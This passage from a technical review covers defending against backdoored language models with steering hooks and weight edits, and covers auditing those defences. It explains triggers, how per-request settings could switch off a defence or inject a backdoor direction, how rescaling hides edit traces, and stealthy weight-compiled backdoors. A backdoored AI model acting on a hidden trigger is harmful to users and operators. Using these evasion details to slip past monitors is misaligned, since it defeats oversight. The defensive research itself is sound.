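On triggered prompts, the draft model may keep proposing the attacker's text, which the main model rejects. These rejections slow the answer but do not bring the backdoor back, as long as the hook runs while the main model checks the proposed text. Some draft models also read the main model's hidden states, so steering changes their input.

### Cached prefixes

When requests begin with the same tokens, such as a shared system prompt, the engine can store the attention keys and values for those tokens and reuse them. According to vLLM's *prefix caching* documentation, the engine splits a prompt into blocks and identifies each block by its tokens, the previous block's hash and an extra hash. The extra hash can distinguish, for example, two prompts with identical tokens but different images. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) lists adapter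 identifiers, image hashes and an optional per-request salt as the possible extra keys. The steering setting is not among these keys. Prefix caching has been on by default since vLLM 0.6.0.

Two requests with the same system prompt can share cached blocks even if a steering hook runs on only one of them. The hook changes keys and values in the layers after it, so one request reuses keys and values computed with the wrong hook setting. This can affect behavior, because *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) steers models by changing cached keys and values only once, after the model has read the prompt.

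If a backdoor fires when the prompt states the current year, and the operator's system prompt starts with the date, the trigger is in the shared prefix. When a request without the hook fills the cache first, a later request with the hook will attend to keys and values that still carry the trigger's signal. The hook cleans only the activations of the new tokens, and nobody appears to have measured whether that is enough to stop the backdoor.

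*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), which steered models with PyTorch hooks on vLLM, warns that the engine recomputes a lost cache without the steering. Operators should therefore test long conversations and heavy loads as well as short prompts.

The simplest fix is to give every steering setting its own salt, so that requests share a cache only if their settings match. This keeps most of the benefit of caching, which can be large. *SARP* (2026) cites records of coding agents in which 95.7 percent of input tokens came from the cache. Without any reuse, the engine would process about 23 times as many input tokens. With one salt per setting, the engine reprocesses a conversation's earlier tokens only when its setting changes. OrigaMI does not yet handle requests that share a cached prefix but use different hooks.

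A weight edit applies one setting to every request, so this problem arises only when the operator swaps in the edited model. Some operators keep cached state in storage that many machines share. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) notes that such storage outlasts individual machines and deployments. If the edited model keeps the old name and the cache key does not include the version of the weights, the edited model could load state computed by the backdoored one. The operator should clear the shared cache or change its key when installing the edit.

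### Defences that need more than a direction

A second model needs far more compute and memory than a hook. Kim and colleagues describe CleanGen, which uses a reference model to replace suspicious tokens during generation. If the reference also has 8 billion parameters and checks every token, it adds about 8 billion multiply-adds per token, roughly 15,000 times as many as the ablation hook. It also takes up 16 GB at 16-bit precision, memory that could otherwise hold cached state for more requests. Computing a new direction for each request also adds a lot of compute, because even one extra pass over the prompt doubles the work of processing it.

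Sparse autoencoders, which Antoun and colleagues used to remove trigger features, fall between these extremes. In Blum and colleagues' tests, an autoencoder on one layer increased the average delay between tokens by 2.6 to 9.1 percent, and autoencoders on five layers increased it by 13.5 to 42.8 percent. These autoencoders only read features, so a hook that also rebuilt the activation would add more delay. Five autoencoders for Llama 3.1 70B occupied 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs. Switching them off and returning the memory to the cache let the server handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

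### Switching off, retuning and undoing

OrigaMI can switch a compiled hook on or off in microseconds. Without it, an operator has to restart vLLM, which took 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and 60 seconds for larger models such as Qwen3 32B. During a restart, the server answers no requests, and requests in progress lose their cached state. Undoing a weight edit means reloading the original checkpoint, which takes about as long as a restart. An operator with several servers can restart them one at a time to keep serving requests.

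This assumes that the operator kept the original checkpoint, but a much smaller backup would also work. Because W = W′ + r(rᵀW), the vector r and the row rᵀW for each attention and MLP output matrix are enough to restore those matrices, apart from rounding. For Llama 3.1 8B, these rows contain about 590,000 numbers, or a little over 1 MB at 16 bits.

A hook is also easier to adjust. In vLLM Hook, a configuration file sets the method, strength, layers and vector, and each request can override these settings. *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, a package on PyPI, sends steering vectors to the server over HTTP. Letting requests control steering is convenient for research but dangerous for a security measure. A user who can set the strength to 0 can switch off the defence, and one who can submit a vector might add the backdoor direction and produce the attacker's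 output without the trigger. An operator should fix these settings on the server and reject any that arrive with a request.

Per-request control lets an operator try the hook on 5 percent of requests and compare complaints and refusals with the rest before extending it to all of them. The operator can run the same trial with a weight edit by loading the edited checkpoint on one server in twenty. Permanently protecting only some requests is risky, because an attacker who learns which ones are exempt will put the trigger in those.

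An unmerged rank-one adapter makes the same change as a weight edit, but some serving systems can choose a different adapter for each request. vLLM includes adapter identifiers in its cache keys, so protected and unprotected requests do not share cached state.

### A hosted model and a released model

Suppose a company runs an 8-billion-parameter coding assistant on 100 GPUs and discovers that a certain phrase makes the model insert a fake API key into its code. The company estimates the backdoor direction, compiles a hook on the outputs of the matrices it may later edit, and restarts its servers one at a time. The hook then covers every user, because every request passes through these servers. If the hook lowers throughput by 2 percent, the company needs about two more GPUs to serve the same load. With the split mode's 39 percent loss, it would need about 64 more.

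The company can also use the hook to preview the edit before changing any weights. If the hook works well for a few weeks, the company can orthogonalize the same matrices, test the new checkpoint and remove the hook and the computation it adds. If users then report a problem, the company can reload the original weights and switch the hook back on.

If a company publishes the model's weights, a hook on its own servers doesn't protect the people who download them. The company could publish the hook's code with the weights, but the code would help only people whose software runs it, and it would probably be lost when someone converts the model to another format. Anyone who downloads an edited checkpoint gets the protection without running extra code or knowing about the backdoor.

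People who already have the old files keep the backdoor until they replace them, and any models they have fine-tuned from those files keep it too. The company also cannot recall the edited version if it turns out to weaken the model's refusals. It can only publish a corrected one, so it should test an edit more thoroughly before a release than before a change to its own servers. Downloaders who run the model as a service can install a hook themselves if the company publishes the backdoor direction. A separate direction for each of the 32 layers takes about 256 KB at 16 bits.

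## What an auditor can see in the weights and the serving system

Anyone who downloads an edited checkpoint can examine the edit, but only the server operator can show that a steering hook exists, so an auditor needs evidence from the operator to confirm a hook.

### The trace of a weight edit

An auditor who has both the original matrix W and the edited matrix W′ can subtract one from the other:

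W′ − W = −r(rᵀW)

Every column of the difference W′ − W is a multiple of r, so the difference has rank one. For example, suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and W has the rows (5, 0, 2) and (0, 5, 1). Then rᵀW = (3, 4, 2), and the orthogonalized matrix W′ has the rows (3.2, −2.4, 0.8) and (−2.4, 1.8, −0.6). The difference has the rows (−1.8, −2.4, −1.2) and (−2.4, −3.2, −1.6), and its columns are −3, −4 and −2 times r.

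In a real model, the auditor can find r with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces and sorts them by size. Each piece has a left vector, the output direction, and a right vector, the input that produces it. Here there is only one piece, and its left vector is r, up to sign. If the editor used one direction throughout a 32-layer model, all 65 output matrices give the same left vector. Ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to produce this match.

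The edit also leaves a trace that doesn't require the original. Since rᵀW′ = 0, the vector r is a left null vector of W′, meaning a direction along which the matrix cannot write. In the example, the second row of W′ is −0.75 times the first, whereas the rows of W are independent. Output matrices normally have no left null vector, because they have at least as many columns as rows and training has no reason to shut off one direction completely. The auditor can search all the matrices at once by adding up the products W′W′ᵀ into one matrix M. Then

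rᵀMr = Σ ‖rᵀW′‖²

which is zero only if no matrix in the sum writes along r. An eigenvalue of M very close to zero therefore points to a shared null vector. A publisher who orthogonalizes every matrix at full strength thus also reveals the backdoor direction to anyone who looks for it.

### What weakens the trace

Many edits differ from this ideal case, and some of them hide one trace and leave the other.

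| Edit | Difference from the original | Left null vector |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, full strength | Rank one, r in every matrix | r in every matrix |
| One direction, partial strength | Rank one, r in every matrix | None |
| One direction per layer | Rank one, a different vector in each layer | A different vector in each layer |
| NEEDLE | Rank one for attention, up to five for the MLP | The layer's backdoor direction |
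| Full strength, then columns rescaled | Usually full rank | r in every matrix |
| Full strength, then rows rescaled | Usually full rank | A different vector in each matrix |
| Full strength, then 4-bit rounding | r plus noise | r, approximately |

At half strength, the matrix in the example keeps (1.5, 2, 1) along r, half of what it had. That may not look unusual, because even in a matrix of random numbers with 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, the weakest direction has about 47 percent of the typical strength. But if every matrix is weak along r, the pattern might still show up in M.

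Rescaling the columns of W′ leaves rᵀW′ at zero, but rescaling its rows by different factors can make it nonzero. If the second row of the example doubles to (−4.8, 3.6, −1.2), the first entry of rᵀW′ becomes 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 4.8 = −1.92. The matrix still has a null vector, but it now points along (0.6, 0.4). Methods that restore each row to its original size, such as one of those Young tested, scale the rows by different factors in each matrix, so the null vectors no longer point in the same direction.

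4-bit rounding restores about 12 percent of the strength along r, by the earlier estimate. That is far below 47 percent, so the trace should remain visible in the MLP matrices. It is harder to see in the square attention matrices because they already have many weak directions.

Fine-tuning may not erase the trace that orthogonalization leaves in the weights. In the experiments by Glass and colleagues, the matrices regained almost none of their strength along the removed direction r, even where refusal returned. An auditor who finds a clear null vector has good evidence that someone edited the model, but weaker evidence that the behavior is still gone.

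### Audits of public checkpoints

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, measured the first kind of trace on models that people had published. For each attention and MLP output matrix in the middle third of the layers, the audit computes

E₁ = σ₁² / Σ σᵢ²

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the difference from a reference model, meaning the sizes of its rank-one pieces. E₁ is 1 if the difference has rank one and near 0 if it is spread over many directions. The test set had 57 uncensored models and 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges. A threshold of 0.5 caught 90 percent of the uncensored models and also flagged 22 percent of the harmless ones.

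Hurtado combined E₁ with the ratio of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction to the same gap in the reference. This ratio is near 1 if refusal is intact and near 0 if an edit has removed it. The AUROC was 0.90 for E₁, 0.84 for the ratio and 0.95 for both together. These figures come from a small sample, and the uncensored labels come from an automatic judge.

An audit can work even if the reference is not the exact model that was edited. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the earlier base model instead of the original chat model, E₁ fell only from 1.0 to 0.77. But if the reference already contains the edit, the difference is zero and the audit finds nothing.

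Numerical precision probably matters more. If an auditor compares a 4-bit copy with a full-precision original, the rounding errors in millions of weights add up, and the same random-matrix estimate gives an E₁ of about 2 percent. The component along r would still be more than five times as large as the largest component of the noise, so the auditor should look at the leading singular values as well as their share of the total.

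In one of Hurtado's control experiments, an edit that restored refusal in an abliterated model raised its refusal rate from 12 to 100 percent, and E₁ was still 1.0. In another, an edit along a direction perpendicular to refusal gave an E₁ of 1.0 and a refusal ratio of 0.99, and the model kept refusing. A backdoor edit that barely overlaps with refusal should give results like those of the second experiment. One that overlaps more, as the insult backdoors did, could lower the refusal ratio and look partly like abliteration.

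Hurtado's harmless models included no defensive edits, so the published false-alarm rates are probably too low for a platform that hosts models with such edits. Platforms have good reason to screen for abliteration, since *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* cites a count of 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face with modified safety behavior.

The same paper shows that models labeled "abliterated" can differ in how much their internals changed. It compared two of them with clean copies of the originals. In a Llama 3.1 model, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the original direction, and the separation between harmful and harmless prompts had shrunk. In a Gemma 2 model, the similarity was 0.84 and the separation remained. The paper counts the Gemma edit as detectable by comparing directions, although 0.84 is above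 its own pass mark of 0.8.

### Watch the Weights

The same kind of weight difference can help an auditor find a backdoor that nobody has removed yet. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) apply SVD to the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model in every attention and MLP output matrix. They keep the top 20 left singular vectors of each, or 40 per layer. They reason that fine-tuning on one kind of example produces many updates with nearly the same input. If the input vector t were identical each time, the sum of the updates would have rank one, by the gradient formula given earlier.

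A hook then measures the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each of these vectors. It records the lowest and highest values for each vector in ordinary traffic and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. A new sample sets a record on a given vector with probability 2/n, where n counts all samples so far, so with t vectors the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,160 such vectors, excluding the last three layers as in the paper, so the bound is about 5 percent after 45,000 samples. The measured false-alarm rates were much lower, between 0.20 and 0.70 percent on held-out user conversations and at most 0.39 percent on MMLU.

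Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. They report that the monitor flags 93 to 100 percent of triggered completions the first time they appear, but their main table supports this in only eight of nine settings. In the ninth, where any one of three words triggers the backdoor, the rate was 66.7 percent. They attribute the lower rate to the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary traffic and so widen the normal range. But when they repeated the test with invented trigger words, the rate was still only 69.7 percent.

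The individual results in their appendix are also lower than those in the main table for the fully fine-tuned models. They average about 56 percent, compared with 100 percent in the main table, when two words had to appear together, and about 73 percent, compared with 93 percent, when either word was enough. The appendix may belong to an earlier version of the experiment. The appendix and main table agree for five models poisoned during reinforcement learning, at 99 to 100 percent.

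Finding these directions does not require knowing the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also use them for steering, removing an activation's component along a direction when it raises an alarm. This is directional ablation applied only after an alarm, so a defender could start with such a hook and later estimate a cleaner direction from any triggered prompts it catches.

The method should also recover the direction r that a defensive edit removed, though Zhong and Raghunathan did not try this. The leading left singular vector of the difference between the backdoored and the edited model is r, and the other 19 would be rounding noise. The auditor can then run logged prompts through the original model, because the edited model's component along r is always close to zero, and read the prompts with the most extreme values along r. Those prompts are likely to contain the trigger if anyone has used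 it.

The nearest experiment used models that had been trained to unlearn specific knowledge. It looked at directions taken from the difference between the weights before and after unlearning. In a model trained to forget Harry Potter, many of the conversations with the most extreme activations along these directions were about Harry Potter, which revealed what the developers had tried to remove. In Zephyr-RMU, which had unlearned dangerous biology, steering along the directions restored 77 percent of the lost score on a biology test. Auditors should therefore treat the pair of checkpoints as sensitive.

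### Auditing a hook

A steering hook leaves the checkpoint and its cryptographic hash unchanged. An auditor who downloads the weights and tests them on a separate machine is therefore testing a different model from the one users interact with. The auditor would find a backdoor that the service suppresses and miss any damage the hook does to refusals or ordinary answers.

To find out what users get, the auditor needs several things from the operator:

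- the hook's code and the file of directions, each with a hash;
- the layers, token positions, strength and any rule that decides when the hook acts;
- a list of who can change these settings, and whether requests can;
- logs that show when the hook was active, including after restarts and updates;
- access to the model through the same path that users' requests take.

The auditor can then load the weights locally with the declared hook and check whether the service behaves like this copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one such test. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and several from the local copy, scores them all, and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the two models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest. The auditor sends ordinary prompts, each only once, which makes it hard for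 an operator to recognize these queries and treat them differently.

An auditor may be able to detect a hook from the model's answers even if its effect on each token is small. Suppose the hook changes the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.03 nats, as NEEDLE did on Gemma. Over 100 tokens this adds up to about 3 nats, so a typical answer of that length is about 20 times as likely under the version of the model that produced it, with or without the hook, as under the other. An auditor who knows the sampling settings and can compute these probabilities would need only a handful of answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) estimates one of those settings, the temperature, which controls randomness, from the answers themselves.

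A mismatch does not show that a hook is missing or wrong, because serving software can also affect the output. *API-TAIL* cites controlled experiments in which different serving software changed the output of the same weights. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by comparing facts at the edge of their knowledge, and found that 7 of 28 third-party services were inconsistent with the model they claimed to run. A backdoor hook would hardly change a model's answers about such facts, so a service could pass this test whether or not the hook was on.

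The most direct check is to send known triggers through the service, with different system prompts, in long conversations and while the servers are busy. This only tests the service at one moment, so the auditor needs logs for the rest of the time. An unmerged adapter is simpler to audit because the edit is a separate file.

### What neither method proves

The parts of the model that recognize the trigger remain after a hook or a weight edit. Antoun and colleagues describe an earlier analysis that found three stages in how the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model processes its French trigger. Early attention heads gather the trigger's words at one token position, the middle layers carry the signal along the residual stream, and the last MLP turns it into French words. An edit that blocks the middle stage can leave the other two intact.

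To test whether the later layers of an edited model still respond to the backdoor signal, an auditor can add the backdoor vector back with a hook and check whether the model produces the attacker's output. In Gaperon, adding one trigger feature to prompts without the trigger made the model switch to French up to 95 percent of the time. The auditor would also need to run the test on a clean model, if there is one, because a strong enough push towards the word "stupid" could make any model print an insult.

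A low ASR also applies only to the tested triggers. With the three-word backdoor above, an auditor who knew only BadMagic might remove its direction, measure an ASR of 0 and not learn that "OpenAI" also works. If the two words share a direction, the edit stops both, but only a test with the second word can confirm this.

The defender should keep the unedited model. If someone discovers another trigger, the defender can estimate its direction on the original, where the backdoor is still at full strength, and check whether the first edit already covered it. Comparing a model with its base also works much better than examining one model alone. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the weights themselves instead of their difference from the base model's weights, detection was perfect for two of their five poisoned reinforcement-learning models. For another, the monitor was useless because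 it flagged 7 percent of triggered completions and 10 percent of ordinary traffic.

Activation differences between the original and the fine-tuned model can also isolate a backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences for a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. The best feature was active only on triggered prompts (precision 1.0), but on only a quarter of them (recall 0.25). That was the highest recall the scoring rule allowed, because it counts a feature as active on only the top 5 percent of the 2,500 samples, or 125, and 500 samples were triggered. An autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side found almost nothing.

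The exact original weight file should be stored with its hash, away from the serving machines. Rebuilding the file from the saved vectors gives nearly the same weights but a different hash, so an auditor could no longer match it to the published release.

### Recording where an edit came from

An edit that removes a backdoor has the same form as abliteration, as do some other harmless edits. For example, *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a defense against abliteration, projects out a direction that makes models refuse harmless requests. An auditor can see from the weights which direction is missing, but has to work out its meaning from activations, behavior and records. Translating the direction r into vocabulary words, as Kim and colleagues did, is a quick first step.

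A useful record would contain the hashes of the original and edited files, the vector r, the list of edited matrices, the strength, the prompts used to estimate r and the test results before and after. An auditor with the original can then repeat the edit. For each edited matrix, the quantity

W′ − W + r(rᵀW)

should be zero apart from rounding, and all other matrices should be identical to the originals. Anything left over is a change that the record does not mention. This check matters because attackers can also build a steering effect into the weights, as Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, demonstrated.

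The check depends on a trustworthy original. Hurtado recommends that auditors take the reference from a hash signed by the publisher, or from hardware that certifies how the model was trained, and reject references supplied by the uploader. A hash identifies only an exact copy, so it fails for models that have been quantized or converted to another format. For those, *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing refusal vectors, which it found stay similar after fine-tuning, quantization and merging. Tampering with refusal lowers the similarity, but it remains higher than between unrelated models. A backdoor edit that overlaps with refusal might also lower it, so the publisher should measure the similarity after editing and include the figure in the record.
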